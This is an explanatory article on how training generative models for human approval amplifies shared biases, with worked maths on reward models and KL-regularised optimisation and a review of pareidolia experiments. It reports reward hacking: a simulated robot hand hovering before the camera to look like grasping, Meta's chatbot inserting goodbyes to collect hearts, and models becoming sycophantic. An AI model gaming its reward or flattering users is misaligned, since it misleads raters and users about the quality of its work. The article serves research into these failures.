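# Why generative models find exploits in human perceptual and religious biases

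## What it means for a model to exploit a human bias

Generative models are AI systems that produce text, images or other media. Developers train many of them partly on human approval. People rate outputs or choose between them, and training makes the model produce more of the kind they approve. People also share biases. Most see a face in a random pattern now and then, and many respond to religious imagery with reverence. An output that triggers such a bias can win approval without being better in the way the developers care about, and the model will then produce more outputs like it. There is good evidence that this happens with some perceptual and social biases. The evidence for religious biases is much weaker, and part of the claim is still conjecture.

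### The robot hand

In an early case, researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind taught simulated robots tasks without giving them a scoring rule. A person watched two short video clips of a robot's behaviour and picked the one closer to the goal, and the program adjusted to those choices. OpenAI's blog post announcing the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reports that a robot meant to grasp an object instead moved its hand between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping it.

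The trick worked because depth is ambiguous in a flat image. Fingers gripping a ball and fingers hovering in front of it can cover the same part of the screen. Someone standing next to a real robot would have two eyes and could lean over to check. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in their retelling in *AI Finds A Way* that the raters had a single viewpoint, and they mistook overlap for contact. Hovering is also much easier than grasping, which requires fine finger control, so a program that learns by trial and error will probably find it first. The team's solution fits this explanation, since they fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines into the scene to help raters judge depth.

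One could object that the raters lacked information and were not biased. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) classifies the case under "partial observability", meaning that the rater sees only part of the situation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise groups "camera-angle hacks" with manipulation of the environment rather than with flattery. The objection is partly right, because the camera created the ambiguity. But people still had to interpret what they saw, and enough of them must have seen a grasp for the behaviour to take hold. The evidence is also limited to one anecdote with an animation, and OpenAI did not publish how many raters the hand fooled, or how often.

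### How approval trains a model

The method used to train the hand is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts from a base model, which is the generative model before any training on approval. The developers sample outputs from it and show them to people, usually in pairs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments in which the outputs were clips of one to two seconds. Contractors took three to five seconds over each pair and could also answer "tie" or "can't tell". They were told to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only by events they saw in it. Their recorded choices are an approval signal, which is any record of what people liked or chose (including ratings, clicks and likes) that someone uses to train a model or select its outputs.

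People are too slow and too expensive to judge everything a model does in training. So the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output people will prefer. (In research on image generation the usual term is "human preference model".) It gives each output a score, and the scores have to reproduce the choices. If two outputs have total scores $R_1$ and $R_2$, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

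$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

When two outputs have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person will choose either one is 50%. When one output leads by a point, its chance rises to about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Finally, developers train the generator. It produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers can then collect choices on the new outputs and repeat the process.

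The reward model scores nearly all of the behavior during training. OpenAI taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 human choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time, while the program accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The reward model had to extend whatever rule of thumb the person used to the rest of that experience. The resulting backflip was more elegant than one trained with a scoring formula that the team had spent two hours writing, but extending the person's judgments in the same way spread a mistake in the case of the robot hand.

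RLHF is now one of three components of this stage of training for language models, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The other two are training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where software can check the result, such as mathematics and code. RLHF mostly shapes style and subtler preferences that are hard to quantify. Human approval therefore has the most influence over tone, warmth, format and look, where no software check exists.

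### Exploits without intent

Here, an exploit is a feature of an output that raises approval without raising what the approval was supposed to measure. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-measured example from Meta, which runs the Meta AI chatbot. The team's approval signal was the heart that users can leave on a reply, which only about one message in a thousand gets. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts and gave its score some weight in training, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. They then tested each resulting version on at least a million prompts from real users.

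| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Users tend to leave a heart as a conversation ends, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. So the most heavily trained version began to say goodbye mid-conversation, which helps nobody. When one user typed gibberish, it wished them a fantastic day and said goodbye, turn after turn. Han and colleagues also found that replies had become more cheerful, which some users may have enjoyed, and their figures do not separate that effect from the effect of the goodbyes.

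Reward hacking is the broader term for any system that scores highly on its training measure without doing what the measure stood for. Skalse et al. (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, first defined it formally, as optimising an imperfect proxy for the true reward and performing poorly on the true reward as a result. They call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected score on it can never lower the expected true reward. In the most general setting they consider, where the system may follow any policy, including random ones, this holds only if one of the two reward functions is constant. In principle, then, raising the score on any useful but imperfect proxy can lower the true reward. Whether this happens in practice depends on the model and the training.

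A model can exploit a human bias without intending to. Dharna and colleagues describe how programs in a 2021 competition for the dungeon game NetHack collected points by killing monsters on the early levels and made no progress towards the goal of the game. The programs had no way of knowing that people objected to this. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, makes the more general point that qualities nobody measures can stay neglected without any malice from the system. A model also doesn't need to know any psychology. A large language model's training text contains plenty of it, but the farewells would have spread without it, because some replies happened to include one and those replies scored higher.

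It matters whether raters make the same errors. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. Random errors average out over many comparisons. A shared bias is an error or leaning that most raters have in the same direction, and averaging does not remove it. A thousand people looking through the robot hand's one camera would have given a more precise estimate, but still of the wrong thing. Casper and colleagues note that mistakes can correlate across raters. For instance, when the task is to pick text that satisfies certain constraints, raters can come to favour evasive answers.

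Exploiting a human bias differs from exploiting a fault in the reward model alone. In one test, Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, with a computer supplying error-free answers in place of people. The program that learned Pong this way sometimes avoided losing points but never tried to score, so it repeated the same volley endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of the game, a problem that new comparisons during training prevent. New comparisons would have done little for the robot hand, because they would have come from people looking at the same flat picture.

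### Selection without training

A bias can also shape what a model's audience sees without changing the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. In engagement selection, someone generates a large batch of pictures, posts them, sees which ones get likes and comments, and asks the generator for more like those. The "Shrimp Jesus" pictures that spread on Facebook are the best-known suspected example. The approval signal is the number of reactions, and a person does the job that the training algorithm does in RLHF.

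In the technical literature, the closest parallel to selecting posts by their Facebook reactions is best-of-N sampling, in which software draws N answers from a model, scores them with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that this can make an unwanted feature more common in what users receive, without any retraining of the model. The comparison is loose because reactions depend on who happened to see a post and when, and because the person running the page also changes the prompts between batches. That person may know which sentiment they are playing on, so the process can involve intention, though it is the poster's and not the model's.

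The two routes can also join up. Meta's hearts were ordinary reactions from ordinary users until the company trained on them.

### Pareidolia, awe and piety cues

Three human responses come up repeatedly in arguments about what generative models might exploit.

Pareidolia means seeing a meaningful pattern, most often a face, where none exists, such as in a cloud, a power socket or the scorch marks on toast. An image model trained to win human approval could in principle gain raters' votes with shapes that only resemble faces.

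Awe is the emotion people feel when they encounter something vast that does not fit their existing understanding, such as a canyon or a night sky. If awe also influences how people judge quality, they could rate a grand-sounding paragraph above a plainer and more accurate one.

A piety cue is a sign of religious devotion, such as a sacred figure or a request to answer "Amen", that a person has learned to respond to with reverence. This response depends far more on upbringing and community than pareidolia does, so one group of raters may share a bias that another group lacks.

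Only pareidolia is plainly a mistake. A believer who taps "like" under a picture of Christ may simply mean that they like it, which is not an error. The like becomes a problem when a developer or a ranking system treats it as a judgment of something else, such as the picture's quality or the caption's truth.

### Telling faces from noise, and saying yes

A person who reports many faces in noisy pictures may be good at telling faces from noise, or may need little evidence to say "yes". Psychologists call the ability to tell presence from absence sensitivity, and the amount of evidence someone needs before saying "yes" the response criterion. Suppose three people each look at 200 grainy pictures, 100 with a faint face and 100 with only noise. A "yes" to a face is a hit, and a "yes" to noise is a false alarm.

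| Observer | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 69 | 31 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ben | 84 | 50 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Carla | 84 | 16 | 2.0 | 0 |

Ben finds more of the faces than Anna does, but he is no better at telling a face from noise. He needs less evidence to report a face, so he has more false alarms as well as more hits. Carla has as many hits as Ben with a third of his false alarms, so she is better at telling faces from noise. The last two columns come from the standard formulas, $d' = z(H) - z(F)$ and $c = -\tfrac{1}{2}[z(H) + z(F)]$, where H and F are the proportions of hits and false alarms, and z converts a proportion into a distance along the bell curve. A negative c means a lenient criterion.

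False alarms are the weak spot of an approval signal. Ben says "yes" to a picture of pure noise half the time, and Carla does about one time in six. A thumbs-up is a yes-or-no answer, so Ben's lenience directly affects the data. If he has to choose between two pictures instead, his lenience applies to both and largely cancels out, and he chooses the one that looks more like a face to him. Pareidolia can still influence that choice. But a study showing that a group has a lenient criterion does not show that the group's pairwise choices would steer a model.

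### Three separate questions

The claim that generative models exploit a human bias has three parts that need separate evidence: people have the bias, it enters the approval signal, and optimisation amplifies it, so that the feature becomes more common than it was in the base model's outputs. Shapira and colleagues make a similar division in their analysis of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of accuracy or sound judgement. They separate bias in people's choices, bias in the learned reward and amplification by training, and work out the mathematics that connects them.

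Meta's farewells are one of the few cases where all three questions can be answered, with numbers for the last two. Users like to close a chat with a heart, including "bye" doubled a message's chance of getting one, and training nearly quadrupled the share of replies that contained the word.

The answer to the second question can be no even where the bias is real. Paid raters work from written guidelines, and Lambert lists as an open question whether they follow the guidelines or their own values. Raters may also disagree. If an image of a saint attracts some people and puts off others, a single reward model will tend to reflect the majority's preference, as Casper and colleagues warn, and the devout may be in the minority. The answer to the third question can also be no. Optimisation can do little to reinforce a feature that the base model almost never produces, and a second score, for accuracy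 or helpfulness, can outweigh the score that rewards the feature. An experiment in which people rated a text as more profound after watching a film of mountains would answer the first question for awe. It would not show whether raters at work react the same way, or whether any model has ever learned from that reaction.

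## Why optimising for approval amplifies shared human biases

Training on heart reactions turned a mild tendency among Meta's users into a large increase in goodbyes. Shapira and colleagues worked out how and when such amplification happens. They study sycophancy, but their central result holds for any feature of an output.

### From choices to scores

The formula that converts two scores into a predicted choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. Only the difference between the scores matters. A lead of 2 or 3 points raises the 73% chance that comes with a 1-point lead to 88% or 95%. The model also works in reverse, because the difference in scores equals the natural logarithm of the odds of winning:

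$$r_1 - r_2 = \ln\frac{P(1 \succ 2)}{1 - P(1 \succ 2)}$$

Suppose nobody has asked for faces, but raters choose a picture of a cloud with a face in it 73% of the time over an equally good picture without one. The odds are 73 to 27, and their natural logarithm is about 1, so a reward model that fits these choices will give the face a bonus of about 1 point.

### What training maximises

If developers trained a generator purely for a high score, the best it could do would be to produce the single highest-scoring output every time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes milder versions of this collapse in practice, where a model's text becomes less fluent and more repetitive. To prevent it, developers charge the model for moving away from the base model. For each prompt $x$, the aim is to find the model $\pi$ that maximises

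$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $y$ is an output, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model produces it in response to $x$, and $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for the base model. The reward model's score is $r(x,y)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, in this case over the new model's outputs. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities have moved. It is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{base}})$ over the new model's outputs, and it is zero when nothing has changed. The optimisation pressure $\beta$ sets the price of moving: a large $\beta$ makes the penalty small, so the model can go further in pursuit of high scores. (Many papers use $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty instead, which reverses its meaning.)

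The best possible model has a simple form:

$$\pi^*_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

Each output's new probability is its old probability multiplied by $e^{\beta r}$ and divided by $Z_x(\beta)$, the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the base model's outputs, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. If one output scores 1 point higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of about 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1, 20 when $\beta$ is 3 and 148 when $\beta$ is 5. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) uses the same objective and reaches the same solution for diffusion models, which many image generators use, so the argument also applies to images.

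### How an attribute spreads

Let $g(x,y)$ be a number that records how much of some attribute an output has. Theorem 1 of Shapira and colleagues gives the change in its average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(g,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

The covariance is positive if the base model's outputs with more of the attribute tend to have a larger weight $e^{\beta r}$. The new average of $g$ is the base model's average of $g \cdot e^{\beta r}$, divided by $Z$. Subtracting the old average of $g$ leaves the covariance of $g$ and $e^{\beta r}$, divided by $Z$.

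The theorem requires only that $g$ be bounded. Shapira and colleagues discuss and test only the case where $g$ measures agreement with a user's false belief. The theorem also covers a $g$ that is 1 for pictures that contain a face and 0 for all others, or one that scores how profound a paragraph sounds from 0 to 1.

For an attribute that is either present or absent, the right-hand side becomes

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

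where $p$ is the share of base outputs with the attribute, $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among those outputs, and $m_0$ is its average among the rest. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the base model produces the attribute half the time, and it is zero when the model always or never does.

In the cloud example, the base model puts a face in 10% of its pictures, a face adds a bonus of 1, and the pictures are otherwise equally good. With $\beta = 1$, $m_1$ is 2.718 and $m_0$ is 1, so $Z$ is 0.1 × 2.718 + 0.9 = 1.172. The share of faces rises by 0.09 × 1.718 / 1.172 = 0.13, from 10% to 23%.

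The share of faces stops at 23% because of the penalty. The untrained model scores 0.1 points on average. A model that drew a face every time would score 1 point but incur a penalty of $\ln 10$, or 2.3, for a net score of −1.3. At 23% the net score is 0.16, the highest possible. With more optimisation pressure, the penalty counts for less and the best share of faces rises.

| Optimisation pressure (β) | Faces in 10% of base outputs | Faces in 0.1% of base outputs | Faces in 10%, but plain pictures 1.5 points better |
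|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1 | 23% | 0.3% | 6% |
| 3 | 69% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 94% | 13% | 1% |

The table also shows two limits on the claim. First, a rare attribute needs far more pressure to become common, and one the base model never produces stays at zero however much raters would like it. Second, quality can outweigh the bonus. If plain clouds are better by 1.5 points for some other reason, a face is a net disadvantage of half a point, so training makes faces rarer even though raters are still biased towards them.

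The effect of training accumulates over repeated rounds. Suppose a developer trains at $\beta = 1$, then trains twice more with the same scores, each time using the previous result as the base model. The share of faces rises from 10% to 23%, then to 45% and then to 69%, the same share that a single round at $\beta = 3$ would produce.

### Weak and strong pressure

When $\beta$ is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, and the frequency of a yes-or-no attribute changes by about $\beta\,p(1-p)$ times the difference between the mean score of outputs with the attribute and the mean score of outputs without it. This is the mean-gap condition. By Theorem 2, if the covariance between $g$ and the score is positive on average over the prompts, any nonzero optimisation pressure below some positive threshold makes the attribute more common. For the clouds at $\beta = 0.1$, the approximation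 and the exact formula both give a rise of 0.9 percentage points.

Average scores become an unreliable guide under strong optimisation, because $e^{\beta r}$ gives enormous weight to the few best outputs. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the direction of the effect reverses. To illustrate, suppose that one plain cloud in a hundred is magnificent and scores 3 points, while the other plain clouds score 0 and every cloud with a face scores 1. Faces have the higher average, and at $\beta = 1$ their share doubles from 10% to 20%. At $\beta = 3$ it falls below 3%, because the magnificent clouds outweigh everything else. A handful of extremely high-scoring exploits can also take over even when the average exploit scores badly. The average bonus alone therefore predicts the effects of light training much more reliably than those of heavy training.

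### Picking the best of N

Best-of-N sampling, which keeps the top-scoring of $N$ outputs, has its own version of the result. Let $U_x(y)$ be the fraction of base outputs that score no higher than $y$, so that a median output has $U = 0.5$ and the very best has $U = 1$. Theorem 3 is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best of }N}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(g,\, U_x^{\,N-1}\big)$$

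With $N = 10$, the best output has a weight of 1 and the median output a weight of about 0.002. An attribute becomes more common if it is overrepresented near the top of the ranking. The formula describes the selection exactly if there are no ties, whereas the formula for training depends on training reaching the ideal solution.

Selection takes the highest-scoring picture, however small its lead. Suppose one in ten cloud pictures contains a face and the pictures are otherwise equal. With any bonus for faces, whether 0.01 points or 5, a plain cloud wins only when all $N$ samples are plain, so the share of winners with faces is $1 - 0.9^N$. That is 19% for $N = 2$ and 65% for $N = 10$. Real outputs also differ in quality. If quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, a 1-point bonus for faces brings their share to about 29% at $N = 10$ and 52% at $N = 100$.

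### How raters' bias enters the score

So far the bonus has been a given. Shapira and colleagues trace it to the raters by looking only at mixed pairs, in which one output has the attribute and the other lacks it. No other comparison bears directly on how the two groups should score relative to each other. For each mixed pair, let $P_x(y_1 \succ y_0)$ be the probability that a rater picks $y_1$, the output with the attribute. The bias statistic is the average of the log-odds over all such pairs:

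$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P_x(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P_x(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

Theorem 4 applies when people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity. Its proof shows that the difference in mean score then equals $B(x)$, so the difference is positive exactly when $B(x)$ is positive. A positive bias among raters is therefore enough to make the attribute more common under light training.

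The average log-odds can differ in sign from what the win rate suggests. Suppose nine in ten face-like clouds are charming and beat a plain cloud 60% of the time, while the tenth is grotesque and wins 2% of the time. Face-like clouds win 54% of comparisons with plain clouds, but the heavy losses count for more on the log-odds scale, so $B$ is −0.02. Light training would make faces slightly rarer. A survey that reports only how often people prefer an attribute could miss this.

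Real choices rarely fit the model perfectly. People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four outputs in which $B$ is 0.32 but the best-fitting scores give outputs with the attribute a slightly lower mean score. Theorem 5 limits how far the difference in mean score can fall below the bias. If the reward model's predictions for mixed pairs are off by $\varepsilon$ on average, and the true and predicted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, the difference is at least $B(x) - \varepsilon/[\delta(1-\delta)]$. With a bias of 1, probabilities between 20% and 80% and an average error of 5 percentage points, this lower bound is about 0.69.

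Shapira and colleagues offer only conjectures about why raters would favour agreement. A supportive answer may feel better, or a rater may share the user's misconception, so that the agreeing answer looks correct. They predict that the bias will be strongest where the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, but they do not test this. The people who watched the robot hand fit the second explanation, since they rewarded what they believed was a grasp.

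### Independent errors and shared ones

Raters also make many mistakes unrelated to a shared bias, because they misread, get tired or click the wrong button. If they reverse 30% of their choices at random, a 73% preference for faces shows up as 59%, and the 1-point bonus shrinks to 0.37 but stays positive. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) tested this on four public datasets of human and AI choices, with reward models of up to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of the labels reversed, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. Their predictions moved closer to 50%, but they mostly still ranked the two outputs in the same order.

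Random errors thus weaken the scores without changing which outputs they favour. A developer can compensate by raising $\beta$, because multiplying $\beta$ by a constant has the same effect on the trained model as multiplying every score by that constant (*Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026). This restores the influence of both the genuine preferences and the shared biases.

An error that raters share, by contrast, shifts their judgments in one direction. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider a hypothetical case in which stress affects a fifth of all judgments and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose a validating answer. The overall preference moves from 50% to 53%, which is worth 0.12 points of reward. That is tiny for one pair, but it applies to every pair of that kind, and at $\beta = 5$ it would raise an attribute from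 10% of outputs to 17%. They have no measurements of stressed raters, so the case illustrates the arithmetic and is not evidence that stress has this effect.

People easily confuse bias with correlation. Correlation between raters makes the estimate of what people prefer less certain but, unlike bias, doesn't shift its expected value. For example, if 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and judgments within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters.

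Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove that a developer cannot use votes alone to identify a bias that all raters share, and so cannot subtract it. A well-connected set of comparisons shows how much more one rater favours an attribute than another does. But a shared bias towards an attribute produces exactly the same votes as an attribute that really is worth that much. Someone therefore has to decide on grounds outside the data whether a face makes a cloud better.

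Ferrara and colleagues also tested the effect of a known bias. They took prompts and answers from a public dataset, signed each answer with a first name, and simulated 60 raters who on average favoured names associated with women, and names associated with Black people, by about 1 point each. Then they trained models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the generator directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and aims at the same solution as RLHF. The starting models used each group of names about half the time. After training, the favoured names had a probability of 96% to 99% in models with half a billion and 8 billion parameters. This happened for the names associated with Black people even though a third of the raters leaned the other way.

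The results from real raters were less tidy. In a dataset with 227 annotators, longer answers and answers with formatting such as headings or bullet points won about equally often, each with an advantage of about 1 point. But DPO made the smaller model's answers a third longer, from 289 to 385 tokens (short chunks of text), while hardly changing how often it used formatting. Ferrara and colleagues do not explain the difference. Formatted answers may also tend to be longer, so raters who seemed to prefer formatting could partly have been choosing length, and the study's measure of formatting corrects for length. Preferring longer answers is also not always a bias, since a longer answer is sometimes better.

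These results make the direction of an exploit predictable. Random errors differ between batches of ratings, so nobody can say in advance which quirks they will produce. But because a shared bias appears in every batch, anyone who knows what raters favour and how often the base model already produces it can make a reasonable guess, before training begins, about what will spread. Predicting how far it will spread is harder.

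### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed of monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and two of them apply here. In regressional Goodhart, the measure is an imperfect guide to the goal. A team that drafts basketball players by height alone will get some tall people who play badly, and a developer who selects pictures of clouds by raters' scores will get faces along with quality. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves outputs out of the range where the measure and the goal went together. Raters who liked the hint of a face in an ordinary cloud may never have judged a sky full of faces, which a heavily trained model might draw.

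The damage this does depends on how extreme the errors can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the measure as the goal plus an error. If the error follows a normal distribution, optimising the measure remains useful. If very large errors are common enough, then among the top-scoring items a higher score can mean a worse item. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) simulated best-of-N selection with up to 65,536 samples and found that the winner's true value kept rising with N when errors were normally distributed. A fixed bonus is a mild error by this standard. In best-of-N selection, a cloud with a 1-point bonus for its face can win only if it is at most 1 point worse than the best plain cloud. This limits the loss in quality but doesn't stop faces from becoming very common.

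Experiments on over-optimisation usually measure a different error. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a "gold" reward model stood in for people and supplied the comparisons used to train a second reward model. As training against the second model continued, the gold score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and eventually fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also accounts for the amount of data. It finds that the achievable gain grows with the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. When the amount of data is the limit, going from 10,000 comparisons to 300,000 would increase the gain by only about 17%.

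In these experiments the gold model is right by definition, so every error comes from imperfect learning. If human raters share a bias, a perfect copy of their judgment contains it too. Their approval can then keep rising without any improvement in quality, and if a developer asks similar raters to check the new model, they will say it has improved.

### Reward gaps in real reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on questions with known answers. Each question came with a user's opinion, added either by the team or in an earlier benchmark. In one example, a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and guesses that it does. In others, the user challenges the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, the team generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. They then scored the answers with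 three public reward models, which had about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters and were all trained on human comparisons.

The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. This proportion was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size, and slightly higher when the user challenged the model than when the user only suggested an answer. On most prompts the scores favoured correction, so the theory predicts that light optimisation would make models less sycophantic there.

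The team checked this prediction with best-of-N sampling from a different model. As $N$ grew, the share of sycophantic answers rose on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. That model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before. The best-of-N result is more convincing because the effect reversed with the type of prompt and nothing else about the model changed.

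The 30% to 40% figure is less secure. The instruction to support the user also changes an answer's tone, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have responded to an encouraging style rather than to agreement. They did not control for length or sentiment. In at least one of their prompts, the user asks the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so there is no mistake to correct. They also derive a penalty on agreement that would cancel the amplification, but they have not trained a model with it. They tested only text, so their figures do not measure bias in the reward models that score images.

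The theory also depends on raters favouring agreement, and newer evidence suggests that many barely do. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how strongly answers in three large datasets of human choices endorsed the user's claims. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in a dataset from Anthropic, 8.6 points in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three. Much of the preference for agreement also occurred where the user was right, so agreeing was not a fault.

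The averages hide large differences between datasets, though. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators leaned against it by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute such contrasts partly to how each project collected its ratings. Chatbot Arena's voters may pick whatever they like, whereas Community Alignment's annotators took part in a study designed to capture diverse values. Optimising for Chatbot Arena's votes would therefore push a model towards flattery, while optimising for Community Alignment's ratings would push it slightly away.

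## Experiments on illusory faces and on images built to drive human vision

A rater can vote for a picture of a cloud because of a face in it only if the rater sees the face. Psychologists have measured how readily people see such faces, and vision scientists have used neural networks to design pictures that change what people report seeing. The results are strong evidence that people share certain perceptual biases and that a computer search can find pictures that trigger them.

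### Expecting faces in noise

In *Seeing Jesus in toast* (2014), Liu and colleagues led people to expect faces by having them look for easily visible ones in grainy pictures, and then for fainter ones. Next, they showed participants pure noise, but told them that half of the pictures contained faces. Participants reported a face in 34% of these pictures, according to *No common factor for illusory percepts* (Lhotka, Ischebeck and colleagues, 2023). When the task was to look for letters, the figure was 38%, so the effect of expectation isn't limited to faces.

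Lhotka and colleagues showed the same pictures to 82 young adults, for 150 milliseconds each, and found a false-alarm rate of only about 10%. In the final block, 25 people reported nothing. This time, the team told participants only that the faces and letters would be very hard to find, so that no one would feel pressured to report things they had not seen. The display time was also shorter, and the screens may have differed, so the instructions may not explain the whole drop.

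If people's ability to tell faces from noise stayed the same, a rise from 10% to 34% corresponds to a shift of about 0.9 in the response criterion. Someone who believes that half the pictures contain a face has good reason to report one on weaker evidence. Pictures of noise alone cannot show whether that ability stayed the same, because they yield false alarms but no hits. In *Flowers in the Attic*, Cropper, McCauley and colleagues (2020) used a design that yields both. Students judged whether patches of noise contained a hidden face or flower. Half the patches did in one experiment, and a quarter did in the other. The students could tell signal from noise equally well on both sides of their field of view.

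Instructions to paid raters could have a similar effect. Raters who are told that many of the pictures contain a certain flaw will probably report it more often.

Lhotka and colleagues also gave participants a task closer to everyday pareidolia. They used 36 colour photographs of woods, clouds and man-made objects, 24 of which contained a face, an animal or a human-like body that a pilot group could find. Participants had ten seconds to click on the figure. Those who found many figures were not especially likely to report faces or letters in noise. The study could have missed a weak link because so many people scored near zero on the noise task. The tasks also differ in that people looking at noise have almost nothing to see and a strong hint about what to look for, while a photograph of bark is clear but can also be seen as something else. Image generators mostly produce clear pictures,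 so the photograph task is probably a better guide to what people rating those pictures would notice.

People who aren't told what to look for see much besides faces. In *Image type reveals evolutionarily shaped perceptual and conceptual mechanisms of pareidolia*, Göbel, Camenzind and colleagues (2026) gave 81 adults five minutes with each of three photographs and a patch of white noise, and asked them to let their imagination run free and draw whatever they saw. The median was nine figures per picture, with no significant difference between photographs and noise. Animals made up nearly 40% of the figures, far more than human faces did. Since participants were trying to find things, the study does not show how many figures they would have noticed unprompted.

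### Fast detection or slow interpretation

Psychologists disagree about how people see a face in a slice of toast. Some think that the person interprets an ambiguous shape as a face, which takes attention and a clear view. Others think that the toast triggers the same fast, automatic process that detects real faces. Saurels, Peluso and Taubert (2024), in *A behavioral advantage for the face pareidolia illusion in peripheral vision*, tested these explanations using peripheral vision. People see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze, so the illusion should fade towards the edge of vision if it depends on interpretation, but survive there if it depends on automatic detection.

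The 24 participants saw two pictures at once, one on the left and one on the right, and had to look at the picture of food as quickly as possible. Some of the food happened to resemble a face. When the pictures were 10.8 degrees from the centre of the screen, participants' eyes moved sooner towards face-like food than towards matching food that didn't resemble a face. At 6.5 degrees, there was no evidence of this advantage.

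The result favours automatic detection. It also avoids the problem of the response criterion, since nobody had to decide whether an accidental face counts as a face. But half the participants had already searched for faces in an earlier round, so faces may still have been on their minds. The pictures in each pair showed the same type of food but could not look identical, and the advantage varied a good deal between pairs. Saurels and colleagues reply that if the face-like food had simply been more eye-catching, it should also have had an advantage near the centre.

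Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024), in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, placed electrodes in the inferotemporal cortex of eight macaques. Many cells in this region respond strongly to faces, and these face cells also responded more to objects with an illusory face than to matching objects without one. The team then cut each picture into quarters and showed them both shuffled, which keeps the parts of the "face" but destroys its layout, and one at a time. A hundred people rated how easily they could see a face in the same kinds of picture.

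The table gives the difference between illusory faces and matching objects, as a share of the difference for whole pictures.

| Picture | Face cells, central area | Face cells, front area | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quarters shuffled | 37% | 57% | 15% |
| Only the quarters with the "eyes" | 75% | 78% | 16% |

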